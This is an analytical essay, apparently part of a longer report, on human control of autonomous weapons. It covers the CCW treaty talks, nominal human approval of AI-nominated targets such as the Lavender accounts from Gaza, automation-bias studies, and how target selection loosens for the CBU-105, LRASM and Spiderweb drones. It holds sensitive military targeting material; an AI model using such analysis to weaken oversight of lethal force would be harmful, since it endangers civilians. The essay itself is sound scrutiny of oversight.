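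The commander of the radar-hunting munition would not want it to hit a radar on the roof of a hospital. If the munition responds only to the radar signal, its behavior cannot reflect that reason, so it fails the tracking condition wherever there might be radars on hospitals. The same munition might meet the condition over open sea, where every matching radar is on a warship. It would fail the tracing condition if the crew had no idea how the seeker tells radars apart and the engineers had no idea where the crew would use the munition.

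On this account, an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An operator who approves everything does not help meet either condition, so a developer cannot satisfy them just by adding a button. However, a government can argue that its people exercised control months earlier, through design and testing, and that nobody needs to look at the target. The two conditions are also matters of degree, and inspectors have no defined way to measure either.

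Diplomats adopted the idea of human control but gradually weakened the obligation. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft no longer included that prohibition. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure this judgement and control through measures such as limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements.

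More cuts came on the last day of the September talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations. American and Russian diplomats got the group to delete requirements that the weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Xinhua has an obvious interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, but Austria's account is consistent with the report. Austria's delegate complained a week later of deleted paragraphs and fundamental last-minute changes from "a few delegations", according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference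 of the High Contracting Parties*.

The deleted requirements were the ones an outsider could have checked. A tester can measure whether a weapon is reliable, and an investigator can ask for evidence that someone reviewed a target. Shortly before the session, the ICRC had called the provisions on predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful.

The word order also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The chair used the new order when he presented the final report, as Türkiye had on the night of its adoption. "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the earlier phrase but clearly applies only to "judgment" in the new one, so a state could argue that some of the control may come from software. The change may only be a compromise between delegations, since the United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control". Türkiye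 maintained that neither term creates a new legal standard or requires constant direct control of a weapon.

The word "meaningful" is now used mainly outside the official drafts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, still urged states in its headline to preserve "meaningful human control".

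### What the November conference decided

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September report incomplete but sufficient to start negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to start negotiations fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed.

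Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the wording of a negotiating mandate changed, though Løvold favours a treaty and openly criticises the result. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key verbs were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

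The remaining mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the document should be legally binding. The conference set an end date for the drafting but did not promise a treaty. The instrument could become a binding protocol or a set of voluntary principles, and it need not prohibit anything. Because the experts work by consensus, a single state can block a recommendation to make the instrument binding.

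Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are defensible, because states have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument and not just its possible elements, but they left out any wording that would have committed them to rules.

A binding treaty would not automatically solve the problem of definitions. In the press account that Ziegler reproduces, the ban that many countries wanted would cover weapons that can kill "without a human giving the final order to fire". Under that wording, a weapon would fall outside the ban if a person had to tap a screen before it fired. The September definition is harder to evade this way because it also covers identifying and selecting the target, but it does not specify how much a person must contribute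 to count as having intervened.

### The argument over deliberate vagueness

Some of this imprecision is intentional, and there is a serious case for it. A crew defending a ship from a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond and few civilians nearby, while a drone hunting fighters in a town may have minutes and be surrounded by civilians. If a treaty required a person to approve every shot, the ship's defensive gun would be useless against the attacks navies bought it to stop, but a minimum level of human involvement that the gun could meet would be far too low for the drone. The United States made this argument to the expert group in 2018, when it defended the flexible word "appropriate" on the grounds that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation.

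A precise minimum would also be easy to game. If a rule required an operator to look at each target for ten seconds, designers would build in a ten-second timer, but the operator could still see nothing useful in that time. The term "context-appropriate" at least allows someone to argue that ten seconds was not enough.

It is hard to decide who gets to make that argument. Other areas of law rely on vague standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care, but courts apply them case by case until people know roughly what they require. Weapons law has little comparable to this. Governments review their own weapons, usually in private, and outsiders rarely see the reasoning. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that human control is important and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". Each state would then choose the standard and certify its own compliance. Austria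 warned the same meeting about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

The argument from context is convincing against a single worldwide number, but much weaker against a duty to write down how a particular weapon meets the standard. The limits in the December 2025 draft could be set separately for each weapon. The gun could have a radius of a few kilometres and no cap on engagements, while the drone could be limited to one street, one hour and one strike. Once a state records such limits, a commander or an investigator can compare them with what happened, which nobody can do with the word "appropriate" alone.

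Context also doesn't explain the September deletions very well, since it is hard to think of a setting in which an unreliable weapon would be appropriate. ThePrint reported in March that the United States and Russia argue instead that existing law makes new binding rules unnecessary. But 谭 notes that several of the deleted provisions resemble requirements in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The United States had accepted such requirements in a policy it can rewrite or waive, but not in a text that might one day bind it.

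## Human approval that changes little

Neither the US directive nor the CCW definition of September 2026 sets a minimum for the human contribution. An armed force can therefore plausibly keep a weapon outside both definitions by having someone approve each target that software proposes, even if that person almost never rejects one.

An approval is nominal if it satisfies the rule on paper but has little chance of changing the outcome. The way the job is set up can make an approval nominal even when the person giving it is careful and well trained.

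### How an approval becomes nominal

Suppose an analyst reviews buildings that software has proposed for attack. The software has already done most of the selecting, because it scanned 10,000 buildings and showed the analyst 40. The analyst can remove a building from the list but cannot see the other 9,960. The 40th building may be on the list because the evidence against it is strong, or because someone asked for 40 buildings.

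The software can also reverse the burden of proof. Without it, an analyst has to make a case for each attack before it can go ahead. Once software nominates the targets, the unit may accept each nomination unless the analyst finds something wrong with it. An analyst who can't tell whether a target is sound would then let through an attack they would previously have held up.

A reviewer needs both time and evidence to find an error. If the screen shows only a score of 87 and a pin on a map, the reviewer could study it for an hour without learning that the score came from a phone that changed hands last week. Even if the screen links to the phone records, the reviewer cannot read them in 20 seconds.

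Refusing a target also tends to be harder and riskier for the analyst than approving one. Approval takes one tap, while a refusal may require a written reason and an awkward call to a superior, and may lower the analyst's tally for the shift. A mistaken approval can be blamed partly on the software and may never be discovered, but if an analyst refuses a valid target who later kills soldiers, the refusal is on record under that analyst's name alone.

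Fixing one of these problems may achieve little if the others remain. A better screen, for example, won't help an analyst whose commander wants 40 approvals by noon.

### The arithmetic of review

The time available for each decision follows from a simple formula:

Time per item = reviewers × seconds each has available ÷ number of items

Five analysts working eight-hour shifts have a combined 144,000 seconds a day to review targets. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day, they can spend 144 seconds on each. If it nominates 7,200, they have 20 seconds. Unless the staff grows too, faster software weakens the review even if nobody decides to weaken it.

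The value of the review also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which the software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers never refuse a correct one.

| Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
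| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |

Reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors therefore only reduce the share of wrong targets from 10% to about 8%. A tired reviewer may catch fewer. If they rejected only 13.6% of the wrong targets, which was the refusal rate in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, 8.8% of the approved targets would be wrong.

If a share *e* of the nominations is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of wrong targets among those approved is *e*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *ec*). An armed force can lower this share by improving either the software or the review. If the software's error rate fell from 10% to 2%, an approver who caught nothing would leave fewer wrong targets than a careful approver who caught half the errors at the original rate. This is the best argument for light review, but it depends on someone measuring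 the error rate honestly and continuing to do so.

Real reviewers also refuse some correct targets, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of their work. A reviewer who refused a fifth of the 1,000 nominations at random would remove 20 wrong targets and 180 correct ones. The 200 refusals would make the reviewer look strict, but 80 of the remaining 800 targets would be wrong, which is still 10%.

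### What officers reported about Lavender

The best-known account of nominal approval in war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. All six served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

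These officers said that in earlier wars the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, find the address and establish when the person was there. Several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would approve it, according to the Guardian interviews relayed in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

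After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target of this kind, whatever their rank. That added tens of thousands of people whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked, so the army used Lavender to help identify them. According to the officers, engineers trained the software on data about known militants. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar traits and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's rating, judging by a book that the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had written about such a machine.

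At first, officers used Lavender's list only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a person's link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. Four of the sources said Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

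The officers told Abraham that the only remaining identity check for junior targets was for someone to confirm that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer called B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to hear whether a voice was male. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

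This check could not catch the errors that B. thought most common. A militant might have given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, any of whom would pass a check for being male. Even if as many as half of Lavender's errors were women and reviewers caught every one, about 5% of the approved targets would still be wrong, by the arithmetic above. Spending longer on the same check would not lower that figure.

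An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. That is only a rough guide, since the army did not attack everyone on the list and the error rate probably changed. A random sample of 300 names, for example, would estimate the rate to within three or four percentage points, but only for the list as it stood that day. B. recalled that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. At times they also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate found in the original sample would not necessarily apply to those names.

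One officer argued that checking a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time in a war, and that the army had to accept the resulting mistakes. B. trusted the statistics over a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly". An angry analyst could indeed make worse decisions than a program, even with plenty of time. But the software did not keep anger or pressure out of the process, because people under pressure chose the rating at which a person became a target.

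The army probably also had time for a fuller check. B. handled "dozens" of targets a day, and even 50 of them at 20 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a commentary highly critical of the campaign, cites the army's own count of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days. That is about 430 a day, including buildings and other targets that had nothing to do with Lavender. Nine analysts on eight-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each target, and 54 could have spent an hour. Analysts have other work, and good ones are scarce in a war, but these numbers are possible for a large intelligence service. The 20-second checks seem to reflect the procedure B. had to follow more than a lack of time.

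People in this account did make decisions that determined who died, but mostly before or after the approval. They set the rating threshold, decided who counted as an operative, and fixed how many civilians the army could kill along with a junior militant, which two sources put at up to 15 or 20 early in the war. One officer, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. A rule that only requires a human to approve each target would not cover any of these decisions.

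It would also find no autonomous weapon. Three of the sources recalled that the army attacked Lavender's junior targets with unguided bombs, which the US directive excludes. None of the officers described the approval step as a way around a legal definition, and they said the motive was speed.

### The military's reply and the evidence since

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian, which had early access to the interviews. In the reply, which the newspaper published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the newspaper's claims "baseless in fact". It denied using AI that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack.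 It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli officer at Tel Aviv University. The officer, who ran the data science and AI centre of the signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His staff, who first used the system in 2021, ranked the results and chose a threshold. He stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Israeli media covered the lecture at the time, and +972 later obtained footage and slides of it. Perhaps that system was not Lavender, or perhaps the military distinguishes ranking people from identifying them.

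The two sides' claims about human review can both be true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An analyst can be ordered to examine a target independently and in practice spend 20 seconds listening to a voice. The military could do much to settle the question by publishing how many analysts reviewed the targets, how long they took and how many targets they rejected, but its reply contains no such figures.

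A few days after the investigation appeared, a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Both sides therefore accept that the tool existed and helped analysts, but they disagree about what it produced and how carefully anyone checked the output.

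Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations". This makes careful review more important but does not show how much took place. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the evidence points to a greater interest in speed than in accuracy. It also says that outsiders cannot fully test the claims, including those in +972, without access to the military's systems.

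In September 2026, *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One described clearing strikes on homes hundreds of times, knowing that families were inside. The film adds many witnesses, but it does not independently confirm the 2024 report, because the witnesses are anonymous, the lead reporter is the same, and +972 had already published some of the testimony.

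בן קימון (2026) reports in *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, for the Israeli news site ynet, that the military firmly rejected the NAZA documentary's claim that commanders had approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of bystanders. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents the case that the military uses AI to estimate and reduce civilian harm. Neither point is directly about how long an analyst spent checking that a target was the right person.

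In an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. That conclusion depends on how the military used the system, and the most important facts about its use are still in dispute.

Some of these figures are better supported than others. Several officers described the check for male targets and the 90% sample, and four gave the figure of 37,000. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own routine. No outsider has confirmed any of these numbers from the military's records. The accounts of six people with direct experience are still substantial evidence, particularly since some of them defended the practice and had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

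### What experiments show about reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for a task that resembles target identification.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft's identifying features were partly or fully hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether that adviser had finished its testing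 and training, and whether the recommendation was correct.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds where they could. They did so more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two points. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time on an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

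People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25% among those with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it before they learn where it fails. If so, a short introductory course could make operators less critical of an algorithm's advice. But the experiment did not assign people their level of knowledge, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the pattern.

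Switching could be the right choice, because the advice was sometimes right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to a well-tested algorithm. The 23% therefore measures how much advice influences people, not the rate of automation bias. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. An analyst who begins with the machine's nomination has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment may understate the problem in a system like Lavender.

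Professional knowledge does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw unaltered advice. The trial was small, but many errors got through even though the doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, far more time than B. had.

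The effort required to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Requiring some of them to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A military form that requires a paragraph of explanation for every refusal but none for an approval could have the same effect, even if its designers only wanted better records.

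### When human review helps

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Reviewers can still improve on a machine, and the combination tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

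In two experiments, the effect of adding people to an AI system depended on how well they knew the task. In one, people sorted photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the other, people recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The bird experts knew more than the software and could tell when to overrule it. The people judging hotel reviews were close to guessing and could not tell when the AI was wrong, so some of their corrections introduced new errors.

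This suggests that human review adds more when the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't. An analyst watching live video of a house might see children arriving, or notice that the man carrying the phone is 20 years too young to be the target. An analyst who sees only the machine's score, or a summary of the same data, can add little, however conscientious they are. Before the war, the Israeli procedure for targeting senior commanders involved several people and a search through the evidence, which gave reviewers that kind of independent knowledge. B.'s voice check gave reviewers only one fact, which was rarely what they needed to know.

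Horowitz and Kahn found something similar among participants who had done badly during practice. When a recommendation led these participants to switch between a right and a wrong answer, those who knew least about AI switched to the right one only about half the time, while those who knew most did so nearly 70% of the time. The second group seems to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

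Checking a sample properly can also be more useful than checking everything badly. Staff examined several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and learned roughly how often it was wrong, which they could not have learned from thousands of 20-second approvals. The army then used the result to justify dropping the fuller checks. It could instead have checked a new sample every time someone lowered the threshold, and stopped using the list if the error rate rose.

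### The moral crumple zone

Human approval can shift blame even when it doesn't affect outcomes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can protect an automated system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, responsibility falls on the nearest person, who had only limited control over it, while the system and the organisation behind it largely escape blame.

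One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who thought the valve was shut cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the blame fell on them. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice doing so, and they stalled the aircraft. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the conditions that made those mistakes likely.

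The Israeli military's reply leaves its analysts in a similar position. If the directives require an independent examination, an analyst who spends 20 seconds checking a voice has formally broken the rules. The officers say their superiors had given sweeping approval for this practice. An inquiry limited to the directives and the approval record would identify a junior officer who missed a check, but it might never reach the people who set the threshold or decided that one check was enough.

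Elish's idea explains how the wrong person can be blamed, but it does not make every approver innocent. B. knew that the software made mistakes and that his check would miss most of them, but he carried on. The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking system had real power and later called adding them a serious decision. Both the approver and the people who designed the approval process can be responsible.

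Requiring someone to be accountable for each attack is weak protection against nominal approval, because an armed force can meet the requirement by writing down a name. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is stricter because it also requires that person to have understood the system. An investigator could begin to apply it with a record of what was on the analyst's screen, how long it was there, and what would have happened if the analyst had refused.

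## How much a human must select

An operator can make a careful, well-informed choice and still leave the most important decision to the machine. For example, a commander might study reconnaissance photographs for an hour and then order an attack on one enemy tank formation. If the drones arrive later, out of contact, and have to identify which vehicles the commander meant, their software decides what they hit. Under the US directive, the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if their owner intended them to attack only the formation the commander selected.

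### How a selection loosens

The narrowest selection is a single tank that an operator can see on live video seconds before impact. The weapon's owner can loosen that selection in several ways, but only one of them, if taken far enough, changes whether the weapon is classified as autonomous.

| What can loosen | Tight | Loose | Effect on the US label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the target | One tank | A formation of 100 vehicles | None, until the description becomes a type, such as a model of tank |
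| Search area | One field | A whole valley | None |
| Length of the authorisation | Two minutes | Six hours | None |
| Possible change before impact | Parked tank, working data link | Moving tanks, no link | None |

A drone with the least restrictive option in every row of the table could spend an afternoon searching a valley for vehicles that have been moving since the morning. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to finish within the time and area its operators intended, but that rule allows this search if the operator intends the drone to search the whole valley for six hours.

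The Pentagon considers the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles it attacks. The bomb releases 40 small munitions over the group, and each munition finds its own armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. Work (2021), who was deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the bomb works best on a group within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet.

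The other weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), was a small cruise missile for finding hidden missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. That search area is about 2,300 times the size of the CBU-105's target zone. Work counts LOCAAS as autonomous because nobody had picked out the launchers beforehand. Many possible weapons fall between these two.

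### The formation that scattered

Just Security describes a case that falls in this gap. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for them one by one.

A tank that can drive in any direction at speed *v* during a delay of *t* could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)², so doubling the delay quadruples the area. At 30 km/h, a tank could be up to 10 km away after 20 minutes. The circle would cover 314 square kilometres, almost twice the area LOCAAS could search.

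The table shows how this could affect the operator's selection. It assumes a formation of ten tanks, with other tanks of the same model spread evenly across the countryside at one per 20 square kilometres. The drones can recognise the model but cannot tell one tank from another.

| Delay | Area the tanks could be in | Other matching tanks in it | Chance that a matching tank was in the formation |
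|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 km² | 1 | 91% |
| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 4 | 72% |
| 20 minutes | 314 km² | 16 | 39% |
| 40 minutes | 1,257 km² | 63 | 14% |

After 20 minutes, the drones in this example would more often than not hit a tank that nobody had selected. The numbers are invented, and the area would be smaller in practice because tanks keep to passable ground. The other tanks may also be lawful targets, but both armies in Ukraine use the T-72, so a matching tank is not always an enemy one.

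Whether they may do so depends on what "specific target group" means. It could mean ten particular vehicles, wherever they go, which fits the directive's word "discrete". That reading works if a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank since the commander chose the formation. If nobody has followed them, the drones can only look for tanks of the right model, even though the commander's order names ten tanks, and the directive rules out a model of tank as a specific target group.

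The phrase could instead mean a formation that exists only while its members stay together. The directive's examples are a flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of ships, which normally move as a unit. If the group disperses, the drones should break off or ask for a new target. This reading is the easiest to reconcile with the exclusion of types, but it lets an enemy defeat the weapon by scattering. Someone would also have to decide how far apart tanks can be and still count as a formation.

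Limiting a search to an area does not turn a type of target into a specific group. If it did, the exclusion of types would exclude almost nothing, because every mission has some boundary. A brigade would probably still prefer this third meaning, in which the group is whatever enemy tanks are in the search area.

Work argues that once a human has approved an attack on a group, the weapon can destroy any member of it and remain semi-autonomous. This makes sense when the drones must choose among the ten tanks, because the commander wanted all of them destroyed, but it does not help the drones decide whether a tank behind a barn is one of the ten. Gubrud would require a person to act both when a weapon chooses between targets and when it interprets sensor data as showing a target someone had already selected. That would settle the tank case, but it would also rule out the CBU-105, whose munitions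 choose their vehicles within seconds.

The drones in the example should therefore count as semi-autonomous only if something has kept track of the selected tanks. If their designers gave them a routine for finding scattered tanks by model, the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously in that situation, and they should go to senior review. A programme office could still describe the same routine as a way of finding the selected tanks again, and the directive's text does not clearly rule that out.

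### Missiles that find their target after launch

The same problem affects ordinary homing missiles. Gubrud points out that many are launched too far from the target for their seekers to detect it, so they have to find it later. The directive's test for these missiles is that crews "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects only selected targets. This is good advice but a poor way to define a legal category, because it sets no minimum probability, and a crew whose best available tactics raise the probability from 30% to 40% passes.

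Press descriptions of such missiles rarely give enough detail to classify them. The Center for Public Integrity described the Army's Joint Air-to-Ground Missile as able to pick out vehicles to attack "without human say-so". That could mean the missile homes in on a vehicle a soldier has already chosen, or that it searches for any vehicle of the right kind, and the two would be classified differently.

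A data link can let a human update a selection after launch. The StormBreaker, an American glide bomb, can receive target updates in flight from controllers in the air or on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. If the tanks scatter, a controller who can still see them could send the bomb a new position. But the enemy can jam a link, and operators don't have to use one just because the weapon has it.

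Whether the Harpy, the Israeli munition that attacks radars, counts as autonomous depends heavily on what the operator knew. In an interview with Schneider, Horowitz described a pilot who believes an enemy radar is in a certain place and fires a missile that homes in on its signal. That missile is semi-autonomous. A crew that sends a Harpy to wait for any enemy radar to switch on has selected only a class of target, so the Harpy is autonomous in that use. If the crew sent it after one known radar, its use would look much like the pilot's use of the missile.

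The machine's part in the final attack is similar in each case, and so is the risk. Horowitz noted that nobody controls the missile after launch and that the radar might be on top of a school. But the pilot had a particular place to check before firing, while the Harpy's crew would have to check every place in the search area where a radar might appear.

### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

Gubrud argued against labeling the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) semi-autonomous, but he relied on Lockheed Martin's promotional video, which is weak evidence of what the missile can do. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, is a better source. Its *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, from its report on fiscal year 2024, describes a missile that carries a library of threat targets, flies to an initial point by GPS, and then uses onboard sensors to "locate, identify,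 and provide terminal guidance to the target". This description supports the video's depiction of a missile that searches for and identifies a ship, but it doesn't include rerouting around unexpected threats or missiles working as a team.

In the press account *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) reported that in a 2013 test the missile lost contact with its operators halfway to the target, chose which of three ships to attack, and hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter. Whether the missile selected its target depends on the description its operators had given it. If only the freighter matched, the missile found the ship they had selected. If they had described a general class that two of the ships fit, the missile made the selection itself.

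An older missile casts some doubt on the classification. In the early 1980s, the Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which a crew fired towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile didn't find the ship there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship sailing at 30 knots for half an hour, for example, could be 15 nautical miles from its last known position. Work lists this Tomahawk among autonomous weapons, even though its crew had a particular ship in mind. According to its public description, LRASM also flies to a point and looks for a ship.

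There may be a good reason to treat LRASM and the Tomahawk differently, since LRASM's radio-frequency and infrared sensors may let it recognise a particular ship that the Tomahawk's radar could not. The label then depends on how reliably LRASM does this, and there is little public evidence about that. The Navy fielded an updated version in November 2023, before dedicated operational testing began. In March 2024, the Navy fired four of the missiles at a moving target at sea. DOT&E concluded that the missile could hit its target in benign conditions, but that there was too little data to judge its effectiveness in combat. DOT&E planned to put its full assessment in a classified report.

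The next version is due to include a long-range data link. If the Navy used the link to have someone confirm the ship shortly before impact, the semi-autonomous label would be much easier to defend.

### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Using onboard AI, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. The drones in the tank example would need many of the same abilities.

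However, the operation was a much easier case. Parked aircraft cannot scatter in a few minutes, an airfield has a fixed boundary, and the operators selected targets late in the attack. If an operator marked a row of bombers and the drone then lost its link and chose between two of them, it would still be choosing within the group the operator had selected. This use would fit the US directive's semi-autonomous category well. The drone would fit that category badly if its operator sent it to look for military aircraft at any airfield in the region.

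The account is clearer about what the software could do than about what it did. A pilot with a working link could fly a drone by hand until impact, so the AI may have made few of the choices. Claims about an enemy's weapons call for the same caution, and Ukraine is not a neutral source on the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it goes well beyond what Spiderweb's drones reportedly did.

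### The military case for broad selections

Armed forces can reasonably reply that commanders authorised attacks on areas and groups long before weapons could home in on anything, often with terrible results. Work notes that half the bombs US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their targets, so the air force sent as many as 1,000 bombers to hit one target. A circle with that radius covers about 46 times the area of the CBU-105's target zone. A person had chosen each target, but that did little to control where the bombs fell.

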